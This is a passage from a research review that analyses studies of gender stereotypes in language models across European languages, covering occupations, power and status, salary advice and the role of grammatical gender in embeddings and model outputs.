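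| Model | Pronoun | Manager, not assistant | Principal, not teacher | Chef, not sous-chef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | he | 69% | 36% | 54% |
| | she | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-4o mini | he | 94% | 32% | 62% |
| | she | 3% | 7% | 11% |

Both models chose the teacher over the principal more than half the time, even for "he", so the situations themselves also influenced the answers. The gap between the two pronouns is therefore a better measure than the percentage for either one. It was largest for managers and assistants, at 69 points for Gemini and 91 for GPT-4o mini.

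The gap cannot all be due to occupation, because each pair consists of a superior and a subordinate. A chef and a sous-chef do similar work, so the gap of about 50 points in that pair probably has more to do with rank than occupation. Comparing occupations of similar rank, such as nurse and electrician, would have measured the occupational stereotype more cleanly.

In *Gender Representation Bias Analysis in LLM-Generated Czech and Slovenian Texts*, Derner and Batistič (2025) measured the overall balance of women and men in stories. They asked six models per language for 100 short stories set in ordinary places such as a call centre. Another model then counted the masculine and feminine words that referred to people.

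| Model | Masculine words per feminine word, Czech | Masculine words per feminine word, Slovenian |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.02 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.24 | 1.03 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.80 | 1.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.77 | 1.75 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.11 | 2.22 |

The sixth model was different in each language, with a ratio of 3.01 in Czech and 1.71 in Slovenian. The ratios are based on counts of words, not people, so a Czech sentence in which Petra took a breath and picked up the phone adds three feminine words: her name and two verbs. Groups described in the generic masculine count as male.

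The Slovenian stories show how much the default gender varies between models in one language, but not which jobs the models gave to women. A balanced total of masculine and feminine words is weak evidence about occupations, because GPT-4o mini used nearly equal numbers of each in these stories but almost never made the manager a woman in the Italian prompts.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, measured the overall balance and the occupational stereotype separately. They collected 89,253 outputs in English, French and Chinese from 12 models, nine of which contributed French text. The outputs concern 18 jobs, of which the researchers classed eight as female-associated and ten as male-associated. The models either chose a gendered label for the job or wrote a story or news article about it. For each job, the researchers calculated

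$$\text{stereotype}=P(\text{expected gender})-P(\text{other gender}),\qquad \text{balance}=P(\text{woman})-P(\text{man})$$

and averaged the results over the jobs. A stereotype score of 1 means that every character had the expected gender, and a balance of −1 means that every character was a man. The two are not fully independent, because there are more male-associated jobs. A model that made everyone a man would have a stereotype score of (10 − 8)/18, or 0.11.

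In English, the stereotype score was between 0.5 and 0.8 when the models chose a label, but only 0.1 to 0.4 in their stories. In news articles it was close to zero, and most of the people were women. In French, the tasks differed more in gender balance than in stereotype score. The stories were mostly about men, with a balance below −0.4, while the labels and news articles leaned towards women. The same models can show a strong stereotype about the same jobs or almost none, depending on the task.

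In *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses*, Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues (2025) prompted five small Llama models 300,000 times in English, Spanish and German to suggest jobs for a laid-off friend, varying the friend's pronoun and country of origin. Only two of the models could answer in all three languages. All five suggested different kinds of jobs for different genders, but Llama 3 8B Instruct did so least, and Spanish prompts produced the least bias. The researchers compared the answers with a perfectly even distribution, not with employment figures.

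*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) is newer but covers only English. The open model OLMo 3 7B wrote short narratives about people in 15 jobs at four points in its training. Each stage of further training raised the odds of a female character, until they were about three times those of the original model, but the differences between jobs remained. Across all stages, the odds that a secretary was a woman were more than 1,000 times those for a carpenter.

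### Why separate scores cannot be ranked

When Pikuliak and colleagues had systems translate sentences that were mostly about traits into Slavic languages, the masculine share was 16 points higher for male stereotypes than for female ones. In GENDEROUS, the feminine share was at least 33 points higher for female-dominated jobs than for other jobs. The gap for jobs is at least twice as large, but the languages and systems differ, and several other things also make scores for jobs and traits hard to compare.

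Calling occupations "more strongly gendered" than personality traits can mean that they are further from an even split between women and men, or further from reality. Only the first meaning works for both, because traits have no equivalent of employment figures. If 90% of the nurses in a model's stories are women, a researcher can check whether this exaggerates the real share, but there is no real share to check against if 90% of the caring characters are women. Measured by distance from an even split, occupations may appear more gendered than traits simply because some jobs really are done almost entirely by women or by men.

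Job nouns are also subject to the generic masculine, while a German trait sentence such as "Ich bin emotional" is not. This convention pushes the scores for jobs as a group towards the masculine, but it affects comparisons between jobs less because it applies to all of them.

An older attempt to remove this effect shows how difficult it is. In 2024, Biesialska, Solans and colleagues, in *On the Relationship of Social Gender Equality and Grammatical Gender*, tested Polish, German, Spanish and English versions of BERT and RoBERTa, two early masked models. A common method at the time scored the association between a person word, such as "she", and a job as

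$$A=\log P(\text{person}\mid\text{job shown})-\log P(\text{person}\mid\text{job hidden})$$

The second term removes the model's general preference for one pronoun. The method worked in English, but in Spanish, German and Polish the scores for male-dominated, female-dominated and balanced jobs largely overlapped because the job noun itself indicates gender. A model will predict a woman from "enfermera" (female nurse) and a man from "enfermero" (male nurse), whichever gender it associates with nursing. Biesialska and colleagues therefore replaced the jobs with economic sectors, in sentences such as "She works in the fishing sector".

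Sentence length also affects the comparison, because EuroGEST averages the log-likelihood over all tokens. Suppose the masculine version of a sentence has a total log-likelihood 1.0 higher than the feminine version. In a sentence of five tokens, the difference is 0.20 per token, and the relative likelihood of the masculine version is 0.55. In a sentence of 20 tokens, the same total difference is 0.05 per token, and the relative likelihood is 0.51. If the job sentences were shorter than the trait sentences, jobs would look more gendered even if the total differences were the same.

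Item lists differ in how strongly gendered their items are. GENDEROUS includes jobs in which more than nine in ten workers are women, and several adjectives that most people would not associate with either gender. Comparing "midwife" and "bricklayer" with "polite" and "punctual" would make occupations look far more gendered than traits, but using "accountant", "pharmacist", "motherly" and "macho" instead could give the opposite result.

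### A small fair comparison

Swedish allows a fair comparison of occupations and traits because words like "frisör" (hairdresser) and "omtänksam" (caring) have the same form for women and men. Both fit the frame "Han är..." (he is) or "Hon är..." (she is). Neutral sentences in that frame, such as "Han är här" (he is here), measure the masculine default. The numbers below are invented.

| Sentence | Relative likelihood of "han" | Odds of "han" |
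|---|---|---|
| Average of neutral sentences (the default) | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| "Han/Hon är frisör" | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| "Han/Hon är omtänksam" | 0.48 | 0.92 |

If $d$ is the default and $r$ the relative likelihood for a sentence, the shift towards the feminine is

$$s=\ln\frac{d}{1-d}-\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$$

This gives 1.02 for the hairdresser and 0.49 for the caring person, so in this example the job shifts the model about twice as far as the trait.

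Both scores need to be measured against the same default. Suppose the trait score came from another study, with a different frame and a default of 0.80, where the sentence about the caring person scored 0.60. The shift from 0.80 to 0.60 is 0.98 in log-odds, almost as large as the hairdresser's shift, yet the trait would look masculine if its 0.60 were compared directly with the hairdresser's 0.35.

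The choice of words can still decide the result. If "lärare" (teacher) replaced "hairdresser" and scored 0.55, its shift would be 0.20, and the trait would look more strongly gendered than the job. Researchers would need to test many jobs and traits and measure how stereotypical people find each one. Suppose Swedish speakers rated hairdressers at 1.5 on a scale from 0 (no association with women) to 2 (a very strong one), and caring people at 0.8. The shift per rating point would be 0.68 for the job and 0.61 for the trait. The job would still have the larger effect, but mostly because people associate it more strongly with women.

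In Polish, a fair comparison of occupations and traits would have to avoid gendered nouns and adjectives. Present-tense verbs such as "pracuje" (works) have the same form for women and men, so researchers could use them to compare a sentence about working in a hair salon with one about comforting other people. They could do the same in other languages whose present-tense verbs don't mark gender.

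### The order in each language

The clearest evidence that occupations are more strongly gendered than personality traits is in Greek, German and Spanish. It covers translations by four early-2025 systems of English sentences that name both a job and an adjective. The difference is large enough that labelling errors are unlikely to explain it, but better-chosen adjectives could narrow it.

The Dutch results also suggest that occupations are more strongly gendered than personality traits, but the evidence is weaker. Nearly all the feminine translations were of female-dominated jobs, and the adjectives changed the share of feminine translations by only 11 points. However, Dutch has separate feminine words for only some jobs, such as "huishoudster" (housekeeper), so the gap between jobs may reflect which jobs have a feminine word.

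Studies in English and French provide good evidence of both kinds of stereotype but don't reliably show which is stronger. The enormous gap between secretaries and carpenters in OLMo 3 has no counterpart for traits in the same experiment, and Feng and colleagues' results show how much the occupational score changes with the task. The Italian prompts mix occupation with rank, while the Czech and Slovenian stories measure only the default. Ranking jobs against traits in those three languages would require new experiments that put both in matching sentences.

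## Whether models give men power and status

EuroGEST found that models associate leadership with men in most of the languages it covers. But its sentences are short quotations from one person, whereas stories and dialogues can show power as a relation between people, in which one gives instructions and another follows them. According to *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of animal stories, Lucy and Bamman found that GPT-3 mostly described feminine characters by their appearance and associated masculine characters with high power. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and there is only weak evidence that newer models do the same in European languages. There is even less evidence about social status.

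### Workplace dialogues in French, German and Russian

For *Cross-Lingual Gender Bias in LLMs through Workplace Scenario Simulations* (2025), an anonymous team had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o4-mini write 4,050 short dialogues in French, German and Russian. The prompts were in English, and each one combined a job with one of three scenarios:

- A manager tells an AI assistant that they want to promote their best employee in that job to team lead.
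- An AI assistant introduces a new employee to the senior colleague who will be their mentor.
- A supervisor nominates an employee for Employee of the Month.

The promotion and award prompts referred to the employee as "they", so the model had to choose a gender when it wrote the dialogue. The mentor prompt was less neutral, because it offered "[He/She]". The instructions for all three scenarios told the model to be inclusive, which may have led it to write about more women, as a similar instruction did in Kazemi and colleagues' study.

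The team took 15 jobs from US employment statistics and 15 from EU ones, divided equally between male-dominated, balanced and female-dominated jobs. Some of the EU entries, such as "elementary occupations", are statistical categories that no manager would use as job titles. Thirty jobs, three scenarios and three models make 270 combinations per language. The team reports 1,350 dialogues per language, so it presumably generated five dialogues for each combination.

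A program then counted the masculine and feminine words in every dialogue. GPT-4o also judged a random fifth of the dialogues, 810 in all. For each one, it recorded who held authority, who made the decisions and who had the expertise, choosing between a man, a woman, "balanced" and "N/A". It also scored the balance of power from −2 (strongly in favour of women) to +2 (strongly in favour of men).

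| Language | Expertise: woman | Expertise: man | Authority: woman | Authority: man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 65.2% | 33.7% | not reported | not reported |
| French | 57.8% | 40.0% | 28.7% | 37.9% |
| Russian | 53.9% | 42.7% | not reported | not reported |

The team calls this an "authority-expertise paradox" and compares it to the glass ceiling, where employers recognise women's competence but do not promote them to the top. The claim covers all three languages, but the manuscript gives figures on authority only for French and gives none on decisions for any language.

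The French difference is also small for the size of the sample. About 270 of the judged dialogues were in French, so a man held authority in about 102 and a woman in about 77. A rough test of whether the two are equally likely is

$$z=\frac{102-77}{\sqrt{102+77}}\approx 1.87$$

A gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because dialogues from the same prompt tend to be similar. The same calculation gives about 6% for expertise in Russian, but well under 1% in French and German. The judge therefore clearly favours women as experts in French and German, but whether it favours men in authority is uncertain even in French.

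### The expert and the boss are different people

In the promotion and award scenarios, the expert is almost certain to be the employee, because the conversation is about how good they are. The person with authority is more likely to be the manager or supervisor, who decides what happens next. The prompt doesn't give that person's gender, and the dialogue may not either, which would explain why a third of the French dialogues had no man or woman in authority.

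The expertise figures may therefore show little more than how often the models made the employee a woman. They don't show that the models associated competence with women more than with men, because a male employee would have received the same praise. A female employee with a male manager is also only one of the possible pairs.

The French percentages have two possible explanations. Given the prompts, the more plausible one for most of the dialogues is that authority belonged to the manager. In that case, the percentages show only that the models wrote about somewhat more male managers than female ones. The other explanation is that the expert and the person with authority were always the same person. Women would then hold authority in at most half of the dialogues where they were the experts (28.7 out of 57.8), while men could hold it in up to 95% (37.9 out of 40.0). The team could find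 out which explanation is right by recording each person's gender and role separately.

Some of the managers recorded as male may not be men. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) lists French among the languages that use the generic masculine, so a title such as "le directeur" can refer to a manager of any gender. A judge that took the title literally would record a man in authority.

### The judge and the word counts

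GPT-4o judged dialogues it had partly written. The team also told it what percentage of workers in each job are women, and asked it to analyse the dialogue "for gender bias in power dynamics". If a dialogue about a carpenter left the supervisor's gender open, GPT-4o might well assume the supervisor was a man after reading "4.2% female". The manuscript reports no comparison with human readers or with another judge. Judging the same 810 dialogues again without the percentages would show how much the percentages affected the judgments.

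The table shows the average masculine share of gendered words across the three scenarios, along with the judge's power scores.

| Model | French | German | Russian | Average power score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70% | 60% | 71% | +0.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59% | 59% | 55% | −0.18 |
| o4-mini | 58% | 59% | 59% | −0.05 |
| **Average power score** | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.02 | |

The power scores do not show that models generally give men power. Only GPT-4o favoured men on average, and French was the only language with a positive score, meaning one that favours men. The German dialogues leaned slightly towards women. All the averages are close to zero on a scale from −2 to +2, although an average near zero can also result from strong scores in opposite directions. GPT-4o scored +1.125 in promotion dialogues, by far the strongest sign of male power in the study.

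The word counts look more one-sided, but they are hard to reconcile with the judge's ratings. The team assumes that nearly all gendered words in a dialogue refer to the employee. If so, German dialogues should contain mostly feminine words, because the judge found a female expert in 65% of them, but about 59% of their gendered words were masculine.

The German article "der" may be part of the explanation. It is masculine in "der Kollege" (the male colleague) but feminine in "mit der Kollegin" (with the female colleague). The adjective ending "-er", which the program also used as a masculine marker, is ambiguous in the same way. A program that misreads these forms will count some women as men. It can also count men as women by misreading "die", which is both the feminine article and the plural article for every gender. The software can use the surrounding words to tell such forms apart, but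 the team used its small versions and does not report how often they were right.

The German results suggest that ordinary articles distorted the count of masculine words. In French and Russian, GPT-4o's share of masculine words was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than the other two models' shares. In German, all three models were within about one point of each other. A count that mostly picked up ordinary articles would produce this result, whatever gender the models gave the employee.

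The manuscript also has some careless mistakes. It reports a strong bias towards women in Claude's "customer service" dialogues, although none of the three scenarios is about customer service. It describes German as having two genders when it has three. It claims that male characters gave more orders and female characters hedged more, but gives no numbers.

Reviewers at a journal or conference might have caught these problems. The manuscript is on the website of MELT, a workshop on multilingual language technology held alongside the COLM conference in 2025. The MELT Workshop's *Call for Papers* (2025) specified double-blind review but made papers in the workshop track non-archival, so they do not appear in formal proceedings. No version with the researchers' names seems to be public. The study is best treated as a pilot. It provides useful evidence that GPT-4o used more masculine language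 than the other models in French and Russian, but only weak evidence for a gap between expertise and authority.

In Italian prompts from Giachino and colleagues, two small models almost never chose the manager for "she". This is better evidence of a link between men and senior positions, though the prompts cover only three pairs of jobs.

### Asking whether men make better managers

Newer models reject the stereotype when asked about it directly. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models two opposite claims in 12 languages, including French and Russian. One was "Male managers tend to be more effective than female managers", and the other swapped "male" and "female". The models had to pick one of four answers, from "strongly agree" (+2) to "strongly disagree" (−2), and refusals counted as 0. Each model answered each claim 30 times per language.

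Guey and colleagues conclude that all ten models prefer female managers. Their own numbers suggest something different. To combine the two claims, they reverse the sign of the score for the claim about women, so that a negative number always favours women. Claude Sonnet 4 has −1.82 for the claim about men, +0.89 for the claim about women and −0.47 overall. The overall score is the average of the other two:

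$$\frac{-1.82+0.89}{2}\approx-0.47$$

The +0.89 must therefore already have its sign reversed, so Claude's original answers averaged −0.89, which indicates disagreement with the claim that women are better managers. The next table restores the original sign for five of the models.

| Model | "Male managers are more effective" | "Female managers are more effective" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −2.00 | −0.98 |
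| Claude Sonnet 4 | −1.82 | −0.89 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −1.72 | −0.94 |
| Mistral Large | −1.21 | −0.43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.15 | +0.09 |

Nine of the ten models disagreed with both claims on average, and Llama 4 Maverick was close to neutral on the claim about women. A model that treated gender as irrelevant to management would be expected to disagree with both. However, the models disagreed more strongly with the claim about men, and the overall score leaned the same way in all 12 languages. This may be because they treat a claim that belittles women as more offensive than one that belittles men.

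These answers don't contradict the association EuroGEST found between leadership and men, because a model can learn to reject sexist generalisations and still make most of the managers in its stories men.

### Persuasive messages to women and men

A model can also treat women and men differently when it writes to them. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, asked 13 models for short persuasive messages in English, such as one asking a coworker to swap lunch shifts. They sent each of 150 requests twice, once describing the recipient as "female" and once as "male". They did the same with 150 requests for political arguments aimed at a female or male audience, but left out three models that often refused.

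In one example, Llama 3.3 wrote messages to persuade a sibling to learn a language. The message to the brother described a new language as "a game-changer" for their careers, while the one to the sister mentioned the quality time they would spend together. The model's argument against a carbon tax was about household budgets and single mothers for a female audience, and about job losses for a male one.

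GPT-4o compared the two texts in each pair on 19 features, including agentic and communal language. It scored each feature from −3 to +3, and then did so again with the texts in the opposite order, because judges often favour whichever text comes first. If $a$ is the score when the text for a woman comes first and $b$ the score when it comes second, the score for the pair is

$$\epsilon=\frac{a-b}{2}$$

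If the judge gives +2 for communal language in the first order and −1 in the second, the pair scores 1.5, which means the text for the woman was more communal. The average of $\epsilon$ over all pairs is the result for that feature.

The same pattern appeared across the 13 models. Texts for women tended to be more communal, affectionate, polite and emotional, while texts for men were more agentic and direct and relied more on logic. The size of the difference varied. In messages, it was significantly larger for GPT-5 than for the older GPT-4.1, so newer models are not always less stereotyped on this test.

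Pauli and colleagues compared languages using only GPT-5 mini. They kept the requests in English and told the model to reply in one of 15 other languages. Including English, the comparison covered 16 languages, 11 of which are also in EuroGEST: Bulgarian, Danish, English, Finnish, German, Greek, Hungarian, Italian, Slovak, Swedish and Turkish. The differences generally went in the same direction in every language, even in genderless ones such as Finnish and Hungarian, and many of the languages did not differ significantly in the total size of the gap. However, the English instruction named the recipient's gender each time. The model may have planned a stereotyped message in English and then expressed it in Finnish, so the result is weak evidence of what it learned from Finnish text.

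This study uses the same judge as the workplace study, but Pauli and colleagues checked it much more thoroughly. For Llama 3.3's texts, a judge from another company ranked the 19 features similarly, with correlations of 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for arguments. Replacing words such as "woman" and "man" with neutral ones barely changed the ratings, so the ratings did not simply reflect those words. Human readers also found the texts for women warmer and those for men more practical, though they often disagreed about individual pairs. For the other languages, the team translated the replies into English and had GPT-4o judge them again. The new ratings had correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 with the original ones in the ten languages that EuroGEST also covers.

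The study is strong evidence that models use agentic language for men and communal language for women, but agency is not the same as power. A message can appeal to a man's ambition without putting him in charge of anyone. The dominance scale that Urman and colleagues used comes closer to measuring power. Pauli and colleagues included "authority" among their 19 features, but they meant appeals to experts, rules and institutions. Fifteen of their requests were for messages to a boss. Comparing how models address female and male bosses, for example how often they defer or apologise, would be better evidence about power than the full set.

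### Income, education and class

Researchers usually measure social status by income, education, class or job prestige. These measures are imperfect, and income is also a source of power. Few studies seem to have connected any of them to gender in European languages.

StereoTales comes closest, but none of its harmful associations linked women or men to income or education. The models did stereotype status in other ways. Income, education, employment and professional field accounted for most of the harmful associations that Le Jeune and colleagues found, and ten of the 23 models linked high incomes to Jewish characters. The stories therefore contained enough information about status to show a very strong gender difference if there had been one.

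The lift threshold of 2 could still have hidden a moderate difference. If 30% of all characters had low incomes, at least 60% of the women would have needed low incomes for the link to count. A model that gave low incomes to 40% of women and 20% of men would therefore have passed as unbiased.

*BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026), a multilingual study of children's stories, varied gender and social class in its prompts. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, used words such as "forest" and "river" more often in stories about boys, and "kitchen" and "garden" more often in stories about girls. Stories about working-class families featured "market" and "diligent", while those about wealthy families featured "creative" and, again, "garden". Because these comparisons treat gender and class separately, they don't show whether a model's stories place girls in poorer or richer homes when the prompt doesn't specify class.

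There is more evidence about pay, but the clearest figures are in US dollars. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), models recommended salaries for equally qualified women and men. When the prompt stated the person's gender, they recommended $2,408 more for men on average. When only a name suggested it, the average gap across models was $5,820, ranging from $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for a Claude model. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that most of the models it tested, though not GPT-4 or Gemini, assigned women lower pay. The gap was smaller than the real one in the United States. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) found pronounced bias in salary advice from models that showed almost none when they answered test questions in the role of different people.

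Lower salary recommendations could cost women money, whether or not they reflect a stereotype. But a recommended salary is partly a prediction of what an employer will pay, so a model may suggest less for a woman because its training data reflects the pay gap, without associating women with low status. The figures also don't show what a model would recommend in Polish or Portuguese, where it would draw on different wages and different text about work.

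Researchers could get better evidence about status by scoring the prestige of the job suggestions that Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues have already collected for people from 25 countries. This would show whether women receive lower-status suggestions than men from the same country.

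## Whether grammatical gender explains the differences between languages

Some of the differences between languages described so far could come from grammar instead of culture. Grammatical gender can make a model state a person's gender where English would leave it open. It can also change a test score even when the model has no stereotype. And it might shape a model's associations, so that the model calls a bridge elegant in German, where the noun is feminine, and strong in Spanish, where it is masculine. There is good evidence that grammar affects how often models express gender and how they score on stereotype tests, but little evidence that it gives them different stereotypes about people.

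### Sentences that need a gender

A model answering in English can recommend "a good lawyer" without specifying gender, but in Spanish it has to write either "un buen abogado" or "una buena abogada". This choice also comes up outside translation and bias tests, so *Man Made Language Models?* looks for the generic masculine in six models' answers to general instructions.

The need to choose a gender can by itself produce a large difference between languages. In Hackenbuchner and colleagues' experiment, most of the Dutch translations were neutral and most of the Spanish ones were masculine. Spanish required a choice in many sentences where Dutch did not, so the systems could have produced this difference even with identical associations in both languages.

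### When agreement gives away the answer

Suppose a model has to complete "Ella es ____" (she is ____) with "ingeniero" or "ingeniera", the masculine and feminine words for engineer. The pronoun "ella" requires the feminine form, so the model will produce "ingeniera" even if it strongly associates engineering with men. A gendered job title also indicates the gender of the person it describes, which is why Biesialska and colleagues replaced job titles with economic sectors.

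Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, found that this clue can dominate a test's results. They gave sentences such as "My mother, the firefighter, had a good day at work" to English and German versions of BERT, and measured how much the job title changed the probability of the word for the person (here, "mother"). A positive score means the title made that word more probable.

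| Jobs | English, female words | English, male words | German, female words | German, male words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female-dominated | +0.50 | −0.68 | +2.05 | +1.34 |
| Balanced | −0.35 | +0.05 | +2.14 | +1.36 |
| Male-dominated | −0.83 | +0.16 | +2.14 | +1.46 |

The English scores follow the stereotype, while the German ones are almost the same for every group of jobs. "Feuerwehrfrau" can only mean a female firefighter, so it makes "Mutter" (mother) more probable whatever the model associates with firefighting. The test therefore could not have detected stereotypes in German BERT, and its scores don't show that the model had none. They also shouldn't be taken literally, which would mean that the model linked women slightly more to male-dominated jobs than to female-dominated ones.

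### Separating grammar from meaning

Researchers had already met this problem in word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, and gender agreement changes the words around a noun. In Italian, the masculine noun "viaggio" (journey) appears near masculine forms such as "lungo" (long), while the feminine noun "gita" (trip) appears near "lunga". *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg, 2019) found that "viaggio" was not among the ten words with vectors closest to that of "gita", although in English "journey" was among the ten closest to "trip".

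They then compared 529 pairs of nouns for things. In Italian, nouns in same-gender pairs were more similar to each other than nouns in different-gender pairs by 0.057, on a scale where identical vectors score 1. For their English translations, the gap was only 0.009. The gap was 0.076 in German and 0.043 for the English translations, so part of the German gap reflects the nouns' meanings.

Agreement also distorts a common measure of stereotypes, which places each word on a line between "he" and "she". In English vectors, "nurse" scored −0.10, towards "she", and "manager" scored 0.06, towards "he". In Italian vectors, the feminine noun "zuppa" (soup) scored −0.079 and the masculine noun "secolo" (century) scored 0.073. Scores can't be read the same way in both languages, because grammatical gender can give an Italian word a score about as large as that of a stereotyped occupation in English.

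Grammatical gender can also hide a stereotype. McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, trained word vectors on film subtitles in four languages. Words about careers were reliably closer to male words, and words about family to female words, in English and Dutch but not in German or Spanish. This difference may come from grammar rather than culture. In German and Spanish, the link between a noun's grammatical gender and words for men or women had an effect size of 1.9, more than twice the German career–family effect of 0.85. Reducing every word to its dictionary form almost removed the grammatical effect. It also weakened the career–family bias in English and German, perhaps partly because the procedure turned "she" into "he" in English.

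Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, tried to remove only the grammatical part. In Spanish and French vectors, they found one direction, $d_{\text{PCA}}$, from pairs such as "hombre" (man) and "mujer" (woman). They found another, $d_g$, that best separated about 3,000 masculine nouns from about 3,000 feminine ones. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.389, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means that they are identical. The researchers subtracted the overlap to get a direction for social gender:

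$$d_s=d_{\text{PCA}}-\langle d_{\text{PCA}},d_g\rangle\,d_g$$

If both directions have length 1, the subtraction removes $0.389^2$, or about 15%, of the squared length of $d_{\text{PCA}}$. Most of the direction from "man" to "woman" is therefore separate from grammatical gender.

In Spanish, words such as "spoon" lay near the middle of the new direction, while the two forms of each job title lay on opposite sides. In vectors that covered Spanish and English together, "lawyer" was closer to "abogado" than to "abogada", but "nurse" was closer to "enfermera" than to "enfermero". Grammar cannot explain this difference, because both jobs have a masculine and a feminine form, so the vectors contained an occupational stereotype as well as a grammatical signal.

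### Newer work on Spanish, French and Dutch

The older methods gave each word a single vector, while models such as BERT give it a different one in each sentence. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* applies the separation to four such models in Spanish and French. The researchers put nearly 6,000 nouns for things in each language into neutral template sentences. They subtracted the feminine nouns' average vector from the masculine nouns' average and removed the resulting direction from every word's vector.

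This reduced the gap between masculine and feminine nouns for things by 96–99%. Pairs of job titles such as "profesor" and "profesora" (teacher) kept 92% of their gap in the Spanish model BETO, and 76–83% in the other combinations of model and language. Most of the gap between the two forms of a job title is therefore distinct from the gap between masculine and feminine nouns for things.

The remaining gap is not a stereotype, however, because "profesora" means a female teacher. The study did not test whether the words for nurses still leaned further towards women than the words for engineers. It also gives two definitions of the gap. One measures it along the direction that the researchers had removed, which would always give zero. The results must therefore come from the other, which uses a direction for social gender. All four models date from 2020 or earlier.

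Dutch allows a different test because many job titles have both a neutral and a feminine form. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a Dutch BERT from scratch on 508 books. They used pairs such as "koning" and "koningin" (king and queen) to train a classifier that separates male from female words. They then checked whether the classifier placed job titles on the male or female side in sentences such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" (the woman is a plumber). The table shows the share of titles on the female side, calculated from their accuracies.

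| Sentence | Female-dominated jobs | Male-dominated jobs |
|---|---|---|
| About a man, neutral title | 60% | 7% |
| About a woman, neutral title | 60% | 9% |
| About a woman, feminine title | 97% | 83% |

When the job title was neutral, the result hardly depended on whether the sentence was about a man or a woman, but it differed by more than 50 percentage points between jobs. With feminine titles, the results were mostly on the female side, and the difference between jobs shrank to 14 points. The same model can therefore look strongly or only mildly stereotyped, depending on whether the title shows gender. A language that normally uses feminine titles for women could look less stereotyped than Dutch for this reason alone.

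Klein and colleagues could not fully separate the two kinds of gender. Some of the word pairs that trained the classifier differ by a feminine ending, so the classifier may partly detect that ending. Zhou and colleagues' method needs masculine and feminine nouns for things, and modern Dutch mostly doesn't distinguish them. Klein and colleagues suggest using invented job titles such as "blorateur" and "bloratrice", which differ in gender but have no stereotype. Their results describe vectors in a small model, so a modern chatbot might make much better use of the word "woman".

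### Whether grammar shapes the associations

In psychology, Lera Boroditsky and colleagues reported in the early 2000s that German speakers, whose word for bridge is feminine ("die Brücke"), chose more feminine adjectives for a bridge than Spanish speakers, whose word is masculine ("el puente"). Later studies failed to replicate this kind of result.

In *What an Elegant Bridge*, Mihaylov and Shtedritski (2024) tried a similar experiment on Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023. They repeatedly asked it to describe common nouns with adjectives in ten languages, nine of them European. They translated the adjectives into English so that endings such as those in Spanish "bonito" and "bonita" (pretty) could not reveal the noun's gender, then trained a classifier to predict the gender from the translations. In a second version, they trained the classifier on nine languages and tested it on nouns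 in the tenth.

| Language | Trained on the same language | Trained on the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | 69.0% | 60.6% |
| Bulgarian | 68.4% | 62.5% |
| Italian | 68.2% | 60.1% |
| Spanish | 63.3% | 58.8% |
| Latvian | 62.6% | 51.7% |
| Portuguese | 62.0% | 62.8% |
| German | 60.0% | 58.6% |
| Czech | 59.0% | 60.6% |
| French | 56.5% | 54.8% |
| Hindi | 54.3% | 48.8% |
| **Average** | **62.3%** | **57.9%** |

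Guessing would be right about half the time, so the adjectives contain only a little information about gender. Llama 2 7B gave similar averages of 64.6% and 59.1%. The Hindi figure is below 50% and the Latvian one barely above it, although the paper describes the transfer as better than chance even for these languages. The Italian figure somewhat overstates the classifier's accuracy, because the classifier did better on masculine nouns (73.0%) than on feminine ones (54.3%) and the overall score implies that about three-quarters of the test nouns were masculine. Giving both genders equal weight lowers the figure to about 64%.

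The experiment tested descriptions of nouns, so it does not show that the model describes women and men differently. A model could call feminine objects "intricate" without using that word more often for women. The experiment also does not show that grammar caused the choice of adjectives, because nouns of the same gender can also have similar meanings. The word for freedom, for example, is feminine in all nine European languages. If many other abstract nouns are feminine too, adjectives that suit abstract things will help to predict gender across languages.

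*The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics* (2023) tests this explanation on Wikipedia text in German, Spanish, Polish, Portuguese and Hebrew. A simple comparison looks at the adjectives used with feminine nouns and those used with masculine nouns. But the two groups contain different nouns. The researchers therefore estimated how often each adjective $a$ would appear if every noun $n$ had the same gender $g$ but kept its meaning:

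$$P(a\mid \text{do}(g))=\sum_n P(a\mid g,n)\,P(n)$$

In the simple comparison, knowing a noun's gender reduced uncertainty about its adjective by 0.24 to 0.55 bits in the four European languages. With meaning held constant, the reduction was less than 0.0002 bits in each. An earlier study of nine languages, *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings* (2019), also found no sign that grammatical gender influences how people use inanimate nouns. Neither study tested adjectives written by a language model. But models learn from the kind of human-written text these studies examined, so meaning is a more likely explanation than grammar for what the adjective classifier detected.

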